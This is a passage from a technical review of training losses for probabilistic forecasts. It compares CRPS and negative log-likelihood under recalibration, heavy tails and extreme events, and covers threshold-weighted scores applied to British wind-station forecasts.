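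A conformal method can also discard useful information. One common approach builds a new distribution by adding held-out residuals to a point prediction. On a dataset whose outcomes lie in two separate bands, Landsgesell and colleagues found that TabPFN-2.5 predicted both bands and every version of this method missed them. On ScoringBench, applying the method to TabICLv2 worsened its mean CRPS rank from about 14 to about 32. The versions that adjusted the width to each case's estimated difficulty had low coverage errors, so the better coverage came with worse discrimination.

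### Calibration penalties

A calibration penalty adds λ times a measure of miscalibration to the training loss, which can be the NLL, CRPS or pinball loss. The measure is usually how far the PIT values in a batch are from uniform. The share of PIT values below a given level changes in jumps, so the program has to smooth it before computing a gradient. Wessel and colleagues apply the same idea to the tails alone.

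Larger values of λ improve calibration but worsen the NLL and CRPS and make forecasts wider. Dheur and Ben Taieb tried six values from 0 to 5 and chose the best-calibrated value whose validation CRPS was at most 10% above the lowest. With λ chosen this way, every penalty they tested significantly improved the NLL mixture's calibration without harming CRPS, NLL or sharpness. For the CRPS mixture, a penalty based on the entropy of the PIT values had little effect on CRPS and NLL, while penalties on the average calibration gap made the forecasts less sharp.

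Training with a penalty needs no held-out calibration set, but it calibrated networks less well than recalibration did, even when the recalibration used the training data. Networks trained with a penalty and then recalibrated were no better calibrated than networks that were only recalibrated, and they tended to have worse CRPS and NLL.

### The difference that remains between losses

Recalibration can remove the entire difference between forecasts from networks trained with two different losses. Suppose half the cases have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and half have 3, and a network predicts the correct mean but can output only one σ for all cases. Training with the NLL gives a σ of 2.24, and training with the CRPS gives 1.88. After recalibration, both networks give the same forecast, which is the predicted mean plus the overall distribution of the errors.

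| Network | CRPS before recalibration | CRPS after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| One σ, trained on the NLL | 1.208 | 1.195 |
| One σ, trained on the CRPS | 1.201 | 1.195 |
| Correct σ for each case | 1.128 | 1.128 |

The remaining gap of 0.067 is due to a lack of discrimination. The networks with one σ don't distinguish quiet cases from noisy ones, and a correction that is the same for every input can't add that information. If the two losses lead to different means, or to a different ratio between the widths for quiet and noisy cases, the correction doesn't remove that part of the difference either.

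In Dheur and Ben Taieb's experiments, the recalibrated networks' PIT values were close to uniform on nearly all datasets, so little of the difference in overall calibration remained. It is less clear how much of the difference in CRPS remained, because they report ranks and standardised effects, which can't be converted into a percentage of the original gap. If a network will be recalibrated, it is more informative to compare the losses after that step, since an advantage before it may come entirely from errors that recalibration would have fixed.

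## Heavy tails and extreme outcomes

Recalibration relies on held-out outcomes, so it can't correct the forecast probability of an event too rare to appear among them. For such events, the training loss and the assumed shape of the tail matter more. The CRPS can be a poor training loss here because its expected value is infinite if the outcomes have no finite mean, it barely changes when a small probability is wrong, and its average depends mostly on the cases with the largest spread.

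### Outcomes without a finite mean

Extreme value theory describes the amount by which an outcome exceeds a high threshold with the generalised Pareto distribution. With a scale of 1, the probability of exceeding the threshold by more than x is

$$(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}$$

where ξ is the shape. Far out in the tail, a tenfold increase in x divides this probability by 100 if ξ = 0.5, but only by 10 if ξ = 1. The mean is finite only for ξ below 1. The Cauchy distribution, which is Student's t with one degree of freedom, has tails as heavy as those with ξ = 1.

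If the true distribution has no finite mean, every forecast has an infinite expected CRPS. The average CRPS over a training set is still finite, but it tends to grow as the set gets larger, because a few huge outcomes dominate it.

Training is still possible in principle when the expected CRPS is infinite. Gradient descent depends only on how the loss changes, and the difference between two forecasts' losses can have a finite expectation even when neither loss does. For example, if the outcomes follow a standard Cauchy distribution, the true forecast's CRPS is on average 0.108 lower than that of a Cauchy forecast with twice the scale.

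The usual ways of computing the CRPS can fail for heavy-tailed forecasts even when the integral that defines it is finite. For a Cauchy forecast, the energy form subtracts one infinite average from another. The published formula for Student's t requires more than one degree of freedom, and the one for the generalised Pareto distribution requires a shape below 1. Yet for a standard generalised Pareto forecast with shape 1.5 and an outcome of 1, the integral is 1.57.

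If the true mean is infinite, a network that keeps its tail parameter within the limits of the CRPS formulas can't output the true distribution. The NLL doesn't need this restriction. The expected NLL of a correct standard Cauchy forecast, for example, is 2.53.

### Noise draws in the gradient

The CRPS gradient with respect to a normal forecast's σ is bounded when computed from the closed formula, but not when estimated from samples. If a network produces each ensemble member as μ + σε, the member's derivative with respect to σ is the noise draw ε, which is unbounded. Normal noise rarely exceeds 4 in size, but about one in 10,000 draws of Student's t noise with two degrees of freedom exceeds 100 in size. With two degrees of freedom or fewer, the variance of ε is infinite, and the variance of the gradient can be too.

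The effect of an extreme draw on the gradient depends on how the CRPS is estimated. Suppose a network draws two members, one with ε = 1,000 and one with an ordinary value, and the outcome is ordinary. The extreme draw contributes 250 to the gradient on σ under the uncorrected score and 12.5 under the almost-fair score with α = 0.95. It contributes nothing under the fair score, because its effects on the error and spread terms cancel.

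The fair score has a flat direction that makes it slow to correct an extreme member but also protects training from that member. Under this score, the gradient has finite variance if the noise and the outcomes both have finite means. This protection disappears if the program draws separate samples for the error and spread terms. Clipping the gradient limits the effect of a huge draw, but it also shrinks the contribution of every other case in the batch.

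### Small probabilities, squared

Suppose ordinary levels on a river stay below 8 m, but a dam failure, which has a probability of 0.002, would send the water above 18 m. A forecast gives the failure a probability of 0.001 and is otherwise correct. At every threshold between 8 m and 18 m, its exceedance probability is wrong by 0.001. Over this range, the error raises the expected CRPS by 10 × 0.001², or 0.00001. It raises the expected NLL by

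$$0.002\,\log\frac{0.002}{0.001}+0.998\,\log\frac{0.998}{0.999}\approx0.0004$$

The CRPS and NLL have different units, so we compare them by finding the error in the standard deviation of ordinary levels that would raise each score as much as an error in the rare event's probability. If that standard deviation is 1 m, halving the probability of a dam failure raises the CRPS as much as misstating the standard deviation by 0.8%, and the NLL as much as misstating it by 2%. A network with limited capacity can therefore often improve its score more by slightly improving its ordinary forecasts than by correcting its forecast of the rare event, especially under the CRPS.

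The CRPS can be effective at telling two forecasts apart even when their difference has only a small effect on the loss. If the forecasts differ only in the probability of a dam failure, the expected gap between their average losses reaches two standard errors after about 26,000 cases with the NLL and 32,000 with the CRPS. Either way, that takes at least 50 dam failures. The CRPS is at a greater disadvantage when the forecasts also differ in other respects.

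It also does worse when a model has to learn the shape of the tail. Suppose the true distribution is exponential (the generalised Pareto distribution with ξ = 0), and the model knows the scale but has to learn ξ. The table gives the gradient with respect to ξ at its true value. A negative gradient makes the tail heavier.

| Outcome | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −1.50 | −7.5 |
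| 10 | −1.74 | −40 |

Under the CRPS, an outcome of 10 provides hardly more evidence of a heavy tail than an outcome of 5. As a result, the CRPS estimate of ξ has an efficiency of only 48%, so it needs about twice as many cases as maximum likelihood for the same precision. For the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the efficiency is 81%. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir found in 2012 that CRPS fits estimate ξ poorly.

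### What the tail theorems prove

The weighted CRPS multiplies the squared difference at each threshold by a weight w(x):

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\,\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) proved that even this score can't guarantee a correct tail. For any true distribution and any margin, however small, some forecast has a completely different tail but an expected score within that margin of the best possible.

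Replacing the true distribution above a very high threshold can make a forecast badly wrong about extreme outcomes while barely raising its expected CRPS. Suppose the true distribution is exponential with mean 1, and the forecast matches it up to 7 but has a generalised Pareto tail with ξ = 0.5 beyond that. The level that outcomes exceed once in a million cases is 13.8, but under the forecast it is 65. The expected CRPS is only 0.00000005 above its minimum of 0.5.

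Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended the result to all proper scores. They mix a small share λ of a heavy-tailed distribution F into the true distribution G. However small λ is, F eventually dominates the tail of the mixture. Write D(A, B) for the extra expected loss from forecasting A when B is true. Then

$$D\bigl(\lambda F+(1-\lambda)G,\;G\bigr)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,D(G,F)$$

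The proof uses the hypothetical case where outcomes follow the mixture, so forecasting the mixture is at least as good as forecasting G. A fraction 1 − λ of these outcomes is drawn from G and the remaining λ from F. G's total advantage over the mixture on the first group therefore can't exceed its total disadvantage on the second. As λ shrinks, so does the largest possible advantage. The bound is useful only if D(G, F) is finite.

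The extra CRPS is λ² times the Cramér distance between F and G, and the extra NLL is at most −log(1 − λ), which is about λ for small λ. With λ = 0.001, the NLL rises by at most about 0.001, and the CRPS by a millionth of the Cramér distance. Neither loss can guarantee the correct tail, but the CRPS can be far less sensitive to errors in it.

Asking for the tail index as a single number doesn't help. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring function has its lowest expected loss only at the true index. A mixture of two distributions with different indices has the index of the heavier-tailed one, however small that distribution's share. But the difference in expected loss between reporting one index and reporting the other changes linearly with the share. If the score favored the correct index for each distribution alone, this difference would be zero for some mixture of the two, and the wrong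 index would then score as well as the right one.

In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) reply that the same argument would rule out scoring forecasts of ordinary quantities such as the variance. Mixing in a tiny share λ of a suitable distribution can change the variance to almost any value while hardly changing the expected score. If the number of cases times λ is small, the data contain almost no outcomes from the added distribution, and no method could detect it.

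Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, add that Taillardat and colleagues put no upper limit on the threshold where the tail changes, so it could lie above any value we will ever observe. Wessel and colleagues also point out that statisticians routinely use the logarithmic score to fit extremes successfully.

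These replies are convincing about the theorems. The theorems show that a good average score is no evidence about the tail beyond the data. This is a reason to distrust extrapolation under any loss, but not to prefer one proper score to another.

Taillardat and colleagues also compare forecasters who misjudge the tail within the range of the data. The truth is a generalised Pareto distribution with scale 1 and shape 0.1, and each forecaster multiplies both parameters by the same factor. They conclude that the CRPS can't separate a forecaster who doubles the true extreme quantiles from one who halves them. By their formula, the expected score is 0.68 for factors of both 0.5 and 1.63, compared with 0.58 for the true distribution. The true level exceeded once in 1,000 cases is 10, but the forecast level is 4.1 with the smaller factor and 20.8 with the larger. Any loss can rank an underestimate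 and an overestimate equally, but a user who cares about floods would hardly consider these two forecasts equally good.

### Stations with different extremes

Averaging the CRPS over many locations adds another problem, because an error of the same relative size counts for more where the noise is greater. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues give the example of extreme rainfall across a region. Each place has built its infrastructure to suit its own extremes, so accuracy matters equally everywhere. But a model can improve its average CRPS most by improving its forecasts for places with large extremes.

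The scaled CRPS of Bolin and Wallin removes this dependence on scale for the whole distribution. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues consider that stricter than necessary if only extremes matter. They call a score locally tail-scale invariant if it gives the same penalty to small errors of the same relative size in the distribution above a threshold, whatever the scale of the extremes.

To get such a score, they scale the weighted CRPS in the same way. With a threshold u, let v(x) be the larger of x and u, so that every value below the threshold becomes u. Written as a loss, the scaled score is

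$$\frac{E|v(X)-v(y)|}{E|v(X)-v(X')|}+\tfrac12\log E|v(X)-v(X')|$$

The score does not require a probability density, which is an advantage over the logarithmic score. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues used it to compare models of water levels in the Great Lakes, extreme rainfall in the north-eastern United States and air pollution in northern Italy.

This score could be unstable as a training loss. Suppose a forecast gives a 0.1% probability of exceeding the threshold, by 1 unit on average. If the outcome exceeds it by 1 unit, the denominator is 0.002 and the loss is almost 500. The logarithmic score for an event with that probability is 6.9.

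### Why weighting extreme cases backfires

Multiplying the loss by a larger weight when the outcome is extreme, or including extreme cases more often in the training data, makes the score improper. The lowest expected loss then belongs to the distribution whose density is proportional to w(y)g(y), where w is the weight and g is the true density. If the true probability of a storm is 10% and storms count three times as much as other outcomes, the forecast with the lowest expected loss gives a storm a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

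Wessel and colleagues took a weighting that Hess and Boers had designed for single-valued rainfall forecasts and applied it to the CRPS when fitting a regression that corrects wind forecasts. The weighted fit had a 26% lower CRPS than the ordinary one on test cases where the wind exceeded the station's 90th percentile. But its forecasts of whether the wind would exceed that level had an 18% worse Brier score, because it predicted strong winds far too often. Evaluating only the cases with extreme winds would have hidden this overprediction, a problem meteorologists call the forecaster's dilemma.

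### Training above a threshold

Weighting the thresholds instead of the outcomes keeps the score proper. The usual threshold-weighted CRPS includes only thresholds above a chosen level u:

$$\int_u^\infty\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

The threshold-weighted CRPS that counts only thresholds above u equals the ordinary CRPS after raising every forecast and outcome value below u to u. With u = 22 and a normal forecast with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, an outcome of 23 gives an ordinary CRPS of 1.99 and a threshold-weighted score of 0.80. Any outcome of 22 or less gives a threshold-weighted score of 0.01.

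Wessel and colleagues derived closed formulas for the score under many distributions, including Student's t, the log-normal and the generalised Pareto. They then used the score to train regressions that correct 48-hour wind forecasts from the Met Office's 18-member ensemble at 124 British stations. They set the threshold at each station's 80th or 90th percentile, trained on 21 months of data and tested on the following 15.

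The threshold-weighted score on new data improved on that of ordinary CRPS training by an average of about 0.8% for the lower threshold and 1.3% for the higher one. The largest improvement for a group of stations was about 2.5%. Forecasts above the threshold were also better calibrated. Maximum likelihood did worse than CRPS training on both the ordinary and the threshold-weighted score, so its greater sensitivity to the tail does not guarantee better forecasts of strong winds when the assumed distribution is wrong.

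The ordinary forecasts got worse with the higher threshold, as the CRPS rose by 3.6% on average for a truncated normal distribution and by 2.9% for a truncated logistic one. The tail of a two-parameter distribution is hard to improve without distorting the rest.

Wessel and colleagues reduced the rise in CRPS by training on a mixed loss, the CRPS plus γ times the threshold-weighted CRPS. With γ = 20 and a truncated normal distribution, they kept nearly all the improvement above the threshold while the CRPS rose by only 1.6%. Another option is to train two models and take a weighted average of their CDFs. Giving the CRPS-trained model a weight of 0.6 kept most of the improvement and avoided most of the rise in CRPS, and users can change the weight without retraining.

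The mixed loss is also strictly proper, because it includes the ordinary CRPS. The threshold-weighted score alone is proper but not strictly proper, because it doesn't depend on how the forecast distributes its probability below u. Very different forecasts can therefore have the same expected loss under that score.

Training with a high threshold takes a lot of data. When Wessel and colleagues trained on a single station, the threshold-weighted score didn't improve. They had to pool many stations to get a consistent improvement, and they needed more stations for the 90th percentile than for the 80th. Performance fell near the 99th percentile whatever threshold they had trained with.

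Training on samples was slower and much less reliable than using the formulas, perhaps partly because the gradient is often zero. A member below the threshold u counts as u, so moving it slightly doesn't change the loss. With two members and a threshold at the 97.5th percentile, both members of a typical forecast fall below the threshold about 95% of the time. The network gets no gradient from these cases, even when the outcome was a storm.

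Wessel and colleagues also tested whether the score helps to identify a tail, using 1,000 outcomes drawn from a mixture of a normal distribution with mean 2 and a generalised Pareto distribution with shape 0.5. When only the shape was unknown, they could identify it with either the ordinary or the threshold-weighted CRPS. When the mean was also unknown, they could identify only the mean with the ordinary CRPS and only the shape with the threshold-weighted CRPS. This supports their view that weighted scores can help in practice, at least when the data contain enough exceedances.

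### Penalties for tail miscalibration

A model can have a good threshold-weighted score but poor calibration above the threshold, just as with the ordinary CRPS. Wessel and colleagues therefore penalised tail miscalibration directly in a separate study (preprint 2025; *International Journal of Forecasting*, 2026).

A forecaster is tail calibrated at a threshold if two conditions hold. The outcomes must exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and when they do, the PIT values of the forecast distribution above the threshold must be uniform. The penalty combines both conditions:

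$$\int_0^1\bigl|\,O\,q(u)-u\,\bigr|\,du$$

Here O is the observed number of exceedances divided by the number the forecasts imply, and q(u) is the u-quantile of the PIT values above the threshold. If the forecasts imply 40 exceedances and 50 occur, O is 1.25, so perfectly uniform PIT values still give a penalty of 0.125. Leaving out O made the PIT values more uniform but severely worsened every other measure, because the penalty no longer accounted for how often extremes occur.

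The penalty isn't a proper score, but it is zero for the true distribution. If the model can output that distribution, adding the penalty to a strictly proper score doesn't change the optimum.

The experiment used 72-hour wind forecasts at the same 124 stations, with a threshold of 12.5 m/s, roughly the 97.5th percentile. Wessel and colleagues compared a linear regression, a distributional regression network and a network that outputs samples, training each network 100 times from different random starting points. All 100 distributional regression networks had nearly the same CRPS and nearly uniform PIT values, but above the threshold some were reasonably well calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated. The sampling networks have a more flexible output, but all 100 were miscalibrated above the threshold.

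The table gives the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone, with a weight of 5 on the added term. Negative numbers mean the measure got worse.

| Model | Added term | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Tail penalty | −4.8 | −1.2 | −187 | 65 |
| Linear regression | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.1 | 0.1 | −14 | 45 |
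| Regression network | Tail penalty | −0.1 | −0.7 | −16 | 2 |
| Regression network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 49 |
| Sampling network | Tail penalty | −1.0 | −2.0 | −42 | 57 |
| Sampling network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 49 |

Overall calibration deteriorated by 187%, but the regression had been well calibrated to begin with, so the absolute change was smaller than the improvement in the tail.

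Based on these results, the threshold-weighted CRPS is the safer choice. It improved tail calibration by almost half in all three models and worsened the CRPS only slightly, whereas the tail penalty barely helped the regression network on average. Both terms reduced the variation in tail calibration between repeated training runs. They helped most when the original network was badly calibrated in the tail, and could make a well-calibrated one slightly worse.

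The main constraint is again the amount of data. At this threshold, a batch of 64 cases contains fewer than two exceedances on average, far too few to estimate the quantiles in the penalty. Wessel and colleagues wanted to test higher thresholds but didn't have enough data.

### Weighting quantile levels

A threshold of 12.5 m/s may be extreme at an inland station and ordinary on an exposed coast. Weighting quantile levels instead puts the emphasis on the upper end of each forecast, wherever that lies. The quantile-weighted CRPS adds a weight to the pinball form:

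$$2\int_0^1 w(\tau)\,\rho_\tau\bigl(y-F^{-1}(\tau)\bigr)\,d\tau$$

The weight (2τ − 1)² is zero at the median and 1 at both ends. For a correct normal forecast, it raises the share of the expected score that comes from quantile levels below 0.1 and above 0.9 from 7% to about 25%.

Van den Bergh and Smet (2026), in *Tailored postprocessing of ensemble forecasts with distributional regression networks*, train networks with a two-parameter family of weights that gives a closed formula for the logistic distribution, among others. The weights can penalise forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high, or the reverse, to match a user's costs. Van den Bergh and Smet apply the method to wind power in the Belgian offshore zone.

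When a network outputs separate quantiles, the weights on their losses matter only because capacity and data are limited. Each quantile's expected pinball loss is lowest at the correct value, whatever its weight. The weights also can't provide information about levels beyond the highest one the network predicts.

### Transforming the target

Modellers often train on the logarithm of a skewed quantity, such as rainfall or income. This changes the NLL only by a term that doesn't depend on the forecast, but it changes how much weight the CRPS gives to errors at different thresholds. Taillardat and colleagues show that a weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS of transformed values, where the slope of the transformation is the weight. The logarithm has slope 1/x, so training on logarithms gives a threshold of 100 a hundredth of the weight of a threshold of 1.

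Computing the CRPS on the logarithm of the outcome makes the score depend on ratios instead of differences. For a point forecast, predicting 10 when the outcome is 20 gets the same score as predicting 1 when the outcome is 2. Large cases no longer dominate the average just because they are large, and the finite-mean condition applies to the logarithm instead of the outcome itself. A generalised Pareto distribution with shape 1.5 has no finite mean, but its logarithm does.

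The transformation solves those two problems by making the loss even less sensitive to errors at high values. A transformation that gets steeper, such as squaring a positive quantity, makes the loss more sensitive to these errors and requires outcomes with finite variance.

Transforming forecasts back to the original scale can also cause problems, because the inverse transformation preserves quantiles but generally not the mean. If the network outputs a Student's t distribution for the logarithm, the forecast for the original quantity has an infinite mean, however many degrees of freedom the network predicts.

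### Smaller exponents

Energy scores with an exponent β below 1 also relax the finite-mean condition. Landsgesell and colleagues state that the score is strictly proper among distributions for which the average of |X|^β is finite. With β = 0.5, these distributions include the Cauchy distribution and generalised Pareto distributions with a shape parameter below 2.

Extreme noise draws also affect the gradient less in sampled training. For large draws, the derivative with respect to σ grows like the draw raised to the power β, rather than like the draw itself. With β = 0.5 and t noise with two degrees of freedom, extreme draws therefore no longer make the gradient's variance infinite, even under the uncorrected score.

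But a smaller exponent makes the loss less sensitive to the tail. In the dam example, with β = 0.5, halving the probability of failure adds about 0.000003 to the expected loss instead of 0.00001, while the loss from ordinary levels hardly changes. The pull of an outcome on a member also weakens with distance. With β = 0.5, it is 5 at a distance of 0.01, 0.5 at 1, and 0.05 at 100. The pull grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so the program has to smooth or clip it there. Otherwise, with β = 0.5, members very close to the outcome still make the variance of the gradient infinite.

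The TabPFN copy tuned with β = 0.5 performed well overall, which is a reason to try small exponents for general accuracy, but this doesn't show that they improve forecasts of extremes.

### Heavy-tailed outputs

None of these losses can produce a heavy tail if the network outputs a normal distribution. A Student's t or generalised Pareto output can represent one, and the network can learn to predict from the inputs how heavy it is. Because the CRPS provides little information about the tail parameter, maximum likelihood or a mixed loss with a threshold-weighted term usually trains it better. However, the NLL responds more strongly to extreme values than the CRPS does, so if a few of them are measurement errors, they will make the predicted tail too heavy.

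*DeepLévy* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses mixtures of Lévy stable distributions to forecast volatile time series, such as financial and epidemic data. Each component has parameters for its location, scale, skewness and stability index α. The distribution is normal at α = 2. Its variance is infinite when α is below 2, and its mean generally doesn't exist when α is 1 or below.

Stable distributions generally have no closed formula for the density, which rules out ordinary maximum likelihood, and the CRPS isn't suitable when α may fall below 1. Yang and colleagues instead use the characteristic function, the average of e^{itX}, which has a known formula. Their loss is a weighted average over a grid of frequencies t:

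$$\sum_m w(t_m)\,\bigl|\varphi_F(t_m)-e^{it_m y}\bigr|^2\Big/\sum_m w(t_m)$$

Here φ_F is the characteristic function of the forecast. The CRPS uses the same squared difference, but weights it by 1/t², integrates over all frequencies and divides by 2π. Its weight rises steeply near zero, where low frequencies correspond to large distances. The *DeepLévy* weight, exp(−|γt|^α), never exceeds 1, where γ and α are averages of the predicted scale and stability index. The program treats both averages as constants when it computes gradients. The loss is at most 4 for any forecast and outcome, so its expectation is always finite.

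Yang and colleagues report better results on measures of tail risk than other deep forecasting models. A drawback of the bounded loss is that it does not keep growing as outcomes fall further from the forecast. The evenly spaced frequency grid can also make the loss treat very distant outcomes like ordinary ones. The grid runs from −15 to 15 on standardised data, so with 301 points, for example, the spacing would be 0.1. Waves at those frequencies all repeat after 2π/0.1, or about 63 standard deviations, so outcomes that far apart would give exactly the same loss. Such outcomes do occur in data with infinite variance, and a finer grid only increases the distance at which the loss repeats.
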